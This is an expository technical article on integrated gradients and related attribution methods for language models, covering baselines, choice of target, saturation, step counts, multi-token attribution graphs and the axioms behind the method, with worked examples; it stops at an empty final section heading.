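# Integrated gradients for language models, and how non-linearity misplaces importance

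## Tokens, gradients and the question attribution answers

Input attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input, giving each part a score for its share. Researchers first developed gradient-based attribution for image classifiers, where it scores pixels, and later applied it to language models, where it scores words. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages a model's gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input to the real one.

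Attribution scores are meant to show which words in a prompt a prediction depended on. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, report that a common gradient method usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit after it equally well. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the scores highlighted "dog". For the same prompt and prediction, they highlighted "stop" when the alternative was "walking".

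### From a prompt to a logit

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. Gradient methods treat the embeddings as the input because the numbers in them can vary continuously, whereas a token such as "dog" is discrete and cannot be increased by one per cent.

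*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the transformer as a series of additions. Each position in the prompt has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds the output of an attention block to this vector, then the output of a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

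Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position up to and including i, which yields one number per comparison. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then computes a weighted sum:

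head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, aᵢⱼ is its weight, and W is a matrix that stays the same for every prompt. The operation would be linear if the weights were constants too, but they depend on the vectors they multiply. So how much "dog" contributes to the vector at "from" depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

Modern models also place a normalisation layer before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. Doubling the whole vector leaves the output of either version practically unchanged, which matters for any method that scales embeddings up from zero.

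After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An attribution explains a single number, the target, which the user must choose. The target could be the logit of "barking", its log-probability, or the difference between the logits of "barking" and "crying". The choice matters because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows algebraically that an input that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on any probability. Such an input receives credit if the target is a logit, but none if the target is a log-probability or a difference between two logits. Even a well-chosen token can be too narrow a target. *Jacobian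 Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translation, where many next words would be acceptable and a single-token target explains one arbitrary choice among them. The paper computes separate influence scores for one token's logit, the whole predicted distribution and the model's confidence.

### Gradients, ablation and the baseline

The gradient of the target with respect to an embedding is a vector. Each entry is the rate at which the target changes as the corresponding entry of the embedding increases and everything else stays fixed. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradients for all tokens.

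A gradient measures sensitivity. To turn it into a contribution, the simplest method multiplies it by the input. Input times gradient takes each entry of a token's embedding, multiplies it by the matching entry of the gradient, and adds up the products:

score of token i = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

where f is the target and eᵢ the embedding of token i. Shrikumar and colleagues interpret the product as a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the input to zero. If f followed a straight line between the zero vector and the actual embedding, the estimate would be exact. The method remains in use because it is cheap. *ABLE* (2026), a technique for comparing language models by their attributions, applies it to each token of a multiple-choice question, with the log-probability of each answer option as the target.

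Ablation measures the change in the output instead of estimating it. In the usual procedure, described in Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution, the model runs on the full prompt to get the output's probability p, then runs again with token i removed or masked to get pᵢ. The token's score is p − pᵢ. This takes one extra run per token. There are several ways to remove a token. Deleting it shifts the later tokens to new positions, while Yin and Neubig replace its embedding with zeros, which keeps the other tokens in place.

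Both methods compare the real input with a baseline, which is a reference input from which something is missing. Formally, an attribution for an input x with parts x₁ to xₙ and a baseline x′ is a list of n scores, where the i-th score is the contribution of xᵢ to the output relative to x′. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare its presence with its absence. The baseline they use is a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, though they acknowledge that these embeddings do not correspond to any valid text.

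The choice of baseline determines what the scores measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point for a model trained to fill in masked tokens. The mask token's embedding is a natural baseline for such a model, because the model has learned to treat it as the absence of information at that position. Models trained to predict the next token, such as GPT-2, don't learn an equivalent.

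### Why linear models have one answer

In a linear model the output is a weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the contribution of input i relative to a zero baseline is wᵢxᵢ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

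C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second (the paper misprints the last figure as $1,000). The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, although the second ranks higher by sensitivity. Both rankings are correct because sensitivity concerns what to change, while contribution concerns where the existing total came from.

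In a linear model, the products wᵢxᵢ are the inputs' contributions, because they match the effect of removing any set of inputs. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by exactly w₁x₁, whatever the other inputs are. Setting several inputs to zero lowers it by the sum of their products, and setting all of them to zero lowers it to the baseline. Since the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, input times gradient gives the same products.

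This agreement breaks down when inputs interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 1, and removing either input brings it to 0, so ablation assigns 1 to each. Input times gradient does the same. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Giving each input a score of one half makes the total correct, but removing either input still lowers the output by 1. No pair of scores a₁ and a₂ can match both the single and joint removals, because the single removals require a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, while the joint removal requires a₁ + a₂ = 1.

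Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They examine five methods, including input times gradient, integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time. The scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One score per feature is too few to describe the interactions between features. The six words of the dog prompt, for example, have 63 subsets that could be removed, and only six scores to account for them.

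Some text models are nearly linear. When Ancona and colleagues tested a shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, all the attribution methods were equivalent, and their scores predicted the effect of removing words almost perfectly. This suggests that each word's contribution did not depend on its context. This may not hold for a transformer, because its attention weights depend on the input and multiply other functions of the input. Word meanings also depend on context. For example, putting "not" before "bad" turns a complaint into mild praise, which a fixed score for each word cannot capture.

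### Two senses of "non-linear"

In discussions of attribution, "non-linear" can describe either the function a model computes or the way the model stores a concept, and people often confuse the two.

A function is non-linear when its graph is curved or bent, so that the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs. The softmax, the normalisation layers and the feed-forward blocks all make the function from embeddings to target non-linear, which leads to interaction and saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a small network containing a rectified linear unit, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At the baseline, where both inputs are 0, the unit is active and the network's output is 0.5. When both inputs are −1, the unit shuts off and the output drops to 0.1. The inputs caused the drop, but the function is flat where the unit is off,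 so both gradients are 0 and input times gradient assigns the inputs no credit.

Many interpretability methods assume that a network represents concepts linearly, storing each one as a direction in its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. The distance along a direction is then the amount of that concept, and adding one fixed vector to the representation of "king" should give approximately "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for this assumption and counterexamples to it. For example, some language models represent the days of the week non-linearly, in a circle. The angle on the circle identifies the day, and there is no direction along which an activation contains more or less "Thursday".

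Neither property implies the other. A model could store every concept as a direction and still combine them through a strongly non-linear function. Conversely, suppose that the seven days of the week sit at equal angles on a circle. A weighted sum of the two coordinates can then give each day a logit that peaks at that day's angle, so the step from activations to logits is linear although the concept is not a direction.

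The two properties also cause different errors. With a curved function, the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the total change from the baseline, and a joint effect can be divided among the inputs in more than one way. With a circular representation and a linear read-out, the scores for the logit remain exact, but it is a mistake to read one coordinate's score as the score for "Thursday", because the day depends on both coordinates. If the later layers are curved as well, the straight path from Monday to Thursday can also cause errors. It bypasses Tuesday and Wednesday and cuts across the circle near its centre, where the vector encodes no particular day, and gradients from that region may reflect inputs that do not occur in ordinary text.

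### What makes a score wrong

A score can be wrong only relative to a particular question, so misattribution here means a score that misstates how much the output depends on a token, as judged by a stated test. Suppose a method credits "dog" with 3 units of the logit for "barking", but replacing the embedding of "dog" with zeros lowers that logit by only 0.2. The score is a misattribution with respect to that ablation, though it might still be accurate for another target, or for removing "dog" and "stop" together.

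Two attribution methods can give conflicting scores that both have merit, as Ancona and colleagues showed with a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while scoring pixels by removing them one at a time did not. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order of each method's ranking. The single-removal ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had changed it more. Their explanation is that single removals capture each pixel's effect in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

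Whether an attribution matches a reader's expectations is a poor test of its accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. They took this odd score as a sign of an undesirable correlation in the model, in which case the attribution correctly reflected a flaw in the model. They add that it is hard to distinguish the model's errors from the attribution method's errors by experiment. Ablation does not fully solve this problem, because an input with a piece missing can be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing piece mattered.

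## How integrated gradients computes a score for each token

Integrated gradients (IG) follows the same idea as input times gradient, but it replaces the single gradient at the real input with an average of gradients along the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of the i-th number in the input as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the target, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The variable α marks a position on the path from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient over the path, and the factor in front of it is the change in xᵢ from the baseline to the real input. Their product is the share of the change in F that IG credits to xᵢ. The shares of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

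### How averaging deals with saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the rectified linear unit. The function rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at the input is 0, so input times gradient gives x no credit. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. IG gives x a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. Potts (2022) reproduces both results in a notebook for a Stanford course.

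Trained language models also saturate. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper on the method, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. For each of 20 random passages, they multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by α and recorded the probability of the next word as α rose from 0 to 1. In all but one case, the probability started near zero, varied in the middle of the path and levelled off near α = 1. In those cases, the gradient at the real input was therefore taken where the probability was barely changing.

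In one sentence, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The scores were:

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 | 0.5322 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |

IG gives a positive score to "more", which often comes before "than" in English, and the IG scores add up to a total close to the predicted probability. The plain gradients are tiny, and the one for "more" is negative. The example illustrates saturation well, but it is weak evidence that the individual IG scores are right, because the researchers judged them by whether they made sense.

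IG also showed that the 2017 question classifier, which took "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question, took the phrase "total number" as evidence for a numeric answer. Someone writing rules by hand could turn this useful cue into a new rule.

### The algorithm for a prompt

A computer cannot take the gradient at every point of the path, so in practice IG uses m evenly spaced points. For a language model, the procedure is:

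1. Choose a target and a baseline embedding for each token.
2. Choose m values of α, such as 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
3. For each value, build an interpolated prompt by moving every token's embedding the same fraction α of the way from its baseline to its real value.
4. Run the model on each interpolated prompt and compute the gradient of the target with respect to every embedding.
5. Average the m gradients, then multiply each entry by the matching entry of the real embedding minus the baseline embedding.
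6. Add up the products within each token's embedding to get one score per token.

All the tokens move together in step 3. With a zero baseline, the halfway point of the dog prompt contains all six words at half strength, so the gradient for "dog" at that point depends on a half-strength "from". Ablating "dog" would leave the other words at full strength.

One can also keep some tokens at their real embeddings along the whole path. Their scores are then zero, and the other tokens' scores add up to the full change in output. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which uses IG to find the words that lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a text as a test rather than real use, instead sets the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero. If the instructions also move along the path, some of the change in output comes from them, and the remaining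 scores no longer add up to the total. The study also multiplies the average gradient by the input embedding instead of by its difference from the baseline, which is equivalent only when the baseline is zero.

Small coding errors can be hard to notice for the same reason. Potts's short implementation of IG has a misplaced bracket in the interpolation step. The error makes no difference in his example, where the baseline is zero, but with any other baseline the interpolated points would lie off the path.

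### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose that two tokens have embeddings of one number each, a and b, and that the target is a probability:

F = sigmoid(4a + 2b − 3)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. At the baseline (0, 0) the output is 0.0474, and at the input (1, 1) it is 0.9526, a rise of 0.905. Five steps along the path give these gradients:

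| α | Output | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.142 | 0.487 | 0.243 |
| 0.4 | 0.354 | 0.915 | 0.458 |
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.915 | 0.458 |
| 0.8 | 0.858 | 0.487 | 0.243 |
| 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.181 | 0.090 |
| Average | | 0.597 | 0.298 |

Both embeddings change by 1, so the averages are also the scores. They add up to 0.895, about 1 per cent short of the actual rise. The exact integral gives 0.603 and 0.302, which add up to 0.905. Input times gradient uses only the row for α = 1 and gives 0.181 and 0.090, which together make up less than a third of the rise.

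Both methods give *a* twice as much credit as *b*. Saturation shrinks the scores here without changing their order, because the ratio between the two gradients stays the same along the path. In a network where that ratio varies, the gradient at the end of the path can also rank the tokens differently from the average gradient along the path.

### From a vector to one number

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the last step of the algorithm matters more than it does in this example. Adding up the products gives a dot product:

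score of token i = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ḡᵢ

where eᵢ is the token's embedding, e′ᵢ is its baseline and ḡᵢ is its average gradient. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* computes IG in this form.

The dot product does not depend on the axes used to describe the embeddings. If we rotated every embedding and adjusted the model's weights to undo the rotation, the model would give the same output for every text. The difference vector and the gradient would rotate together, so their dot product and the token's score would stay the same.

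Some researchers instead score a token by the length of a vector, such as its gradient in Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes. A length is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction, and lengths do not generally add up to the change in output.

Another drawback of taking the length of IG's products is that it depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space. Suppose that a token's embedding differs from the baseline by (1, 1) and its average gradient is (3, −3). The products are 3 and −3, so their sum is 0 and their length is 4.24. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the difference becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −4.24). Both products are now 0, so the sum is still 0 but the length has dropped from 4.24 to 0, even though the model computes the same function.

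*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds up the entries first and then takes the absolute value, to measure how strongly each part of a reasoning trace influenced the output in either direction. Its scores do not depend on the axes, but they still lose the sign and completeness.

### Choosing the target

To see how much the target can matter, take a model with only two words in its vocabulary, "barking" and "crying", whose logits are both 0 at the baseline. In the real prompt, "from" adds 3 to both logits, and "dog" adds 2 to the logit of "barking" only. IG then gives:

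| Target | "from" | "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Logit of "barking" minus logit of "crying" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of "barking" | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

"From" raises both logits equally, so it receives credit only in the first row. The second row can also be computed by subtracting the scores for "crying" from those for "barking", because IG's scores for a difference between two targets equal the difference between their separate scores. The probability's scores can't be computed from the logits' scores in this way, because the probability is not a weighted sum of logits.

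The main objection to using a logit is that it includes such shared shifts. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two models can give identical probabilities for every input and still have very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. The researchers altered the network so that one corner of its last pooling layer strongly affected every logit. The probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps based on logits became badly distorted.

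Probabilities have the opposite weakness, since the softmax flattens as a probability approaches 0 or 1. In the sigmoid example, if the target is 4a + 2b − 3 instead of the probability, the function is linear, and IG and input times gradient both return 4 and 2. In tests on image models, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on a single gradient gave noticeably different results for logits and probabilities, and located the relevant part of the image better with logits. But logits can saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an image classifier's logits levelled off along the path, as did the outputs of its intermediate layers.

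The difference between two logits is a good target when there is an obvious alternative to compare with, because it avoids both the shared shift and the flattening that the softmax causes. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* instructs the model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and uses the difference between those two logits. Open-ended text may have no obvious alternative, and the scores depend on which one the user picks. The log-probability compares the chosen token with all the others at once, weighted by their probabilities, but it also flattens when the model is nearly certain.

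### Number of steps and cost

IG with m steps needs m gradients, so it takes about m times as much computation as input-times-gradient. The steps do not depend on one another, so a computer with enough memory can process several at once.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly non-linear. They recommended comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, and using more steps if the two differed too much.

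Step counts vary widely in current work on language models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* uses 50 steps. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses 64 for the much smaller problem of dividing a single attention weight among the components that produced it. It applies the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval and is usually more accurate than using one end.

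Using too few steps can distort a study's result. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies IG to a model's internal components and reports a difference in how similar certain attributions are to each other. The difference was 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four, and 0.26 with seven, the number used in the main analysis. Its direction stayed the same, but with only three steps it would have looked less than half as large. The values for four to seven steps are close enough to suggest that the estimate was settling, although the study did not try more than seven. A transformer's output can also change abruptly over a small part of the path, and even many evenly spaced steps may then miss most of the change.

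### Text with many output tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so a response of M tokens involves M predictions. Each prediction has its own target and scores, and its input includes the tokens the model has already written. In the 2017 translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the probability of each German output token to the English input. The attributions roughly aligned the two sentences, with "und" attributed mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

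Reasoning models are harder to explain because they work through intermediate results. A model might use a number in the prompt to calculate a subtotal, then base its answer on the subtotal. The subtotal then gets a higher direct score for the answer, and the original number may get a low one even though the answer depends on it.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. It used AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of attribution on reasoning tokens rose from about 80 per cent to over 90. The method also became worse at finding the relevant parts of the prompt. The share of key prompt tokens among the top-scoring 10 per cent fell from 26 per cent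 to below 10.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method for tracing credit for an answer back to the prompt. For each generated token, CAGE first scores all earlier tokens using IG or another attribution method. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1. These scores become the weights of a graph's links from earlier tokens to later ones. To score a prompt token, CAGE multiplies the weights along each chain of links from that token to the answer, then adds up the products.

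Suppose that an answer draws 10 per cent of its credit from prompt token p, 30 per cent from prompt token q, and 60 per cent from an intermediate result. If the intermediate result itself draws 80 per cent from p and 20 per cent from q, then the totals are:

p: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

q: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

The direct scores put q ahead of p, but p has more influence once the intermediate result is included. For a whole text, Walker and Ewetz put the weights in a matrix A and compute all the totals at once:

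Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term A covers direct links, A² covers chains of two links, and so on. The series ends because a token can only influence later ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with three tasks: repeating facts from a list, solving arithmetic word problems, and answering questions that require several pieces of information. They compared CAGE with adding up the direct scores from the prompt, using five underlying attribution methods, including IG with 20 steps and the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. They scored whole sentences rather than tokens.

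For the arithmetic problems, they inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompts and measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences whose share of the credit was within 50 per cent of an equal share. They also ran a deletion test on all three tasks, which removes sentences in order of their scores and tracks the probability of the original output. The area under that curve, known as RISE, is lower when the highest-scoring sentences matter most. With IG as the underlying method, the results for arithmetic were:

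| Model | Coverage, direct scores | Coverage, CAGE | RISE, direct scores | RISE, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.297 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

Across all five methods, CAGE improved coverage by 40 per cent on average, but most of that gain came from methods that remove or replace text. For IG the average improvement was about 4 per cent, with slight losses on two of the four models. On the deletion tests, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered every task, model and method with both RISE and a related measure. But the underlying method often mattered more than the graph. On the multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, CAGE improved IG's RISE score, where lower is better, from 0.474 to 0.412, while removing one sentence at a time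 without a graph scored 0.341. That comparison somewhat favours sentence removal, because the test removes sentences in the same way.

CAGE also loses two useful properties of IG scores. Its totals are shares of influence, so they no longer add up to a change in the output, and a sentence that made the answer less likely gets no negative score. Walker and Ewetz defend this by showing that negative weights can make the totals flip sign and grow uncontrollably as they pass through the graph. They also report that removing the normalisation consistently makes the scores less faithful, but in one of their tests, on Qwen 3 8B with a combination of attention and IG, the version without normalisation had a slightly better (lower) RISE score, 0.346 against 0.351.

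Computing time is another obstacle, because the graph needs a separate set of scores for every generated token. With 20 steps of IG, a response of 5,000 tokens requires 100,000 gradients. Pan and colleagues estimate that explaining such a response with IG can take more than ten hours. Their alternative, FlashTrace, treats a span of output tokens as one target and traces credit back through the reasoning in a few passes. It measures how much each token contributes to the model's internal vectors, without using gradients.

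When only the total effect on a response matters, IG can also treat the whole response as one target by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, with the text of the response held constant. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so m steps are enough for a response of any length. A prompt word's score then includes its effect on the probability of the intermediate results as well as the answer, but the scores do not show which part of the response the word affected.

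*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this target but divides the credit differently. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, then works backwards through the network, using the actual change in each operation's output between the two runs instead of its gradient. The scores keep their signs and add up to the change in log-probability, as IG's do, but the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On Qwen3-8B it had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks in a comparison with FlashTrace and five other methods. The comparison did not include IG, so it doesn't show whether DeltaTrace is less accurate than IG, or by how much.

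## What the axioms guarantee and what they do not

Completeness is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used in 2017 to justify IG. By axioms, they meant requirements that an attribution method should meet for every model, input and baseline. They relied on axioms because it is difficult to separate the method's errors from the model's by experiment. They also claimed that the axioms single out IG, but this later turned out to be false as stated.

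### The six axioms

In the table, Aᵢ(x, x′, F) is the score a method gives to feature i. A feature is a single number in the input, which in a language model is one entry of one token's embedding.

| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero score | If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≠ 0 |
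| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G) |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | A(x, x′, aF + bG) = aA(x, x′, F) + bA(x, x′, G) |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero | If F does not vary with zᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0 |
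| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping zᵢ and zⱼ never changes F(z), and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ |

Input times gradient fails the sensitivity axiom on saturating functions such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Implementation invariance excludes methods whose scores depend on how a network computes its function. For example, a network could compute the larger of two numbers directly, or as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through each operation, using ratios of finite changes instead of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that these methods can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

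IG satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of F. It satisfies linearity because gradients and integrals both preserve weighted sums, and it satisfies the dummy axiom because the gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero everywhere. It also preserves symmetry. If two interchangeable features have equal values at the start and end of the straight path, they stay equal along it, so their gradients are equal too. The symmetry axiom rarely applies in a language model, since it requires two embedding entries that are interchangeable and have the same value.

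### Why the scores add up

Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the path. As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

with each gradient taken at position α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG score of each feature, so

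Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sensitivity follows from this result. A feature at its baseline value scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If only one feature differs from its baseline, it therefore receives the whole change in output.

The proof of completeness does not need a straight path. For any smooth path γ(α) from the baseline to the input, one can define

score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dα dα

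and the same argument shows that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. Each path has the same total but may divide it differently.

The proof needs a condition on F, and Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found that the 2017 version of this condition was too weak. It required F to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both requirements and climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would give a score of 0 for a rise of 1.

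Real networks are less strange than this, but they can have creases, where the gradient does not exist. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a crease where x₁ = x₂, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along it. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose slope has an upper limit, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Functions with a continuous gradient always meet this condition.

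### The claim that only IG will do

The uniqueness claim came from economics, where researchers study how to share a project's cost among several parties. Each party's demand corresponds to a feature, and the total cost to the output. IG is the same calculation as Aumann–Shapley pricing, a cost-sharing method from 1974.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) restates Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem that the cost-sharing methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. A monotone path moves each feature in one direction only. The theorem assumes that the cost function is smooth, starts at zero and never falls when a demand grows, and that no party's share is negative.

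Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks. They claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the symmetry argument with F = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight path gives each feature one half, but a path that runs below the diagonal gives x₁ less than x₂, although the two features are interchangeable.

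In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged one alternative to IG, the Shapley value, which also satisfies all six axioms. It switches the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders, so it is an average of many paths. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. The researchers admitted that the choice between these results is partly subjective. They preferred IG because it takes much less computation, and because the Shapley value runs the model on mixtures of baseline and real features that may be unlike anything in its training data.

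Both parts of the uniqueness claim have counterexamples. The first part fails because a neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this allows paths that double back. For F = x₁x₂, one such path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and up to (1, 1), then makes a full lap of the square through (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), ending at (1, 1). The lap subtracts 1 from the score of x₁ and adds 1 to the score of x₂, so the final scores are −1 and 2. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But x₁ gets a negative score for a function that never falls when x₁ rises, which no average of monotone paths could produce.

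The second part fails because a method may choose a different path for each input and baseline. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values at both ends. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that takes the straight path in those cases and curves in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simpler example, in which feature i follows

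γᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) α^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For F = x₁x₂ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 0.5), this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas IG gives 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight paths, but their result shows that symmetry alone does not justify choosing them.

### Repairing the claim

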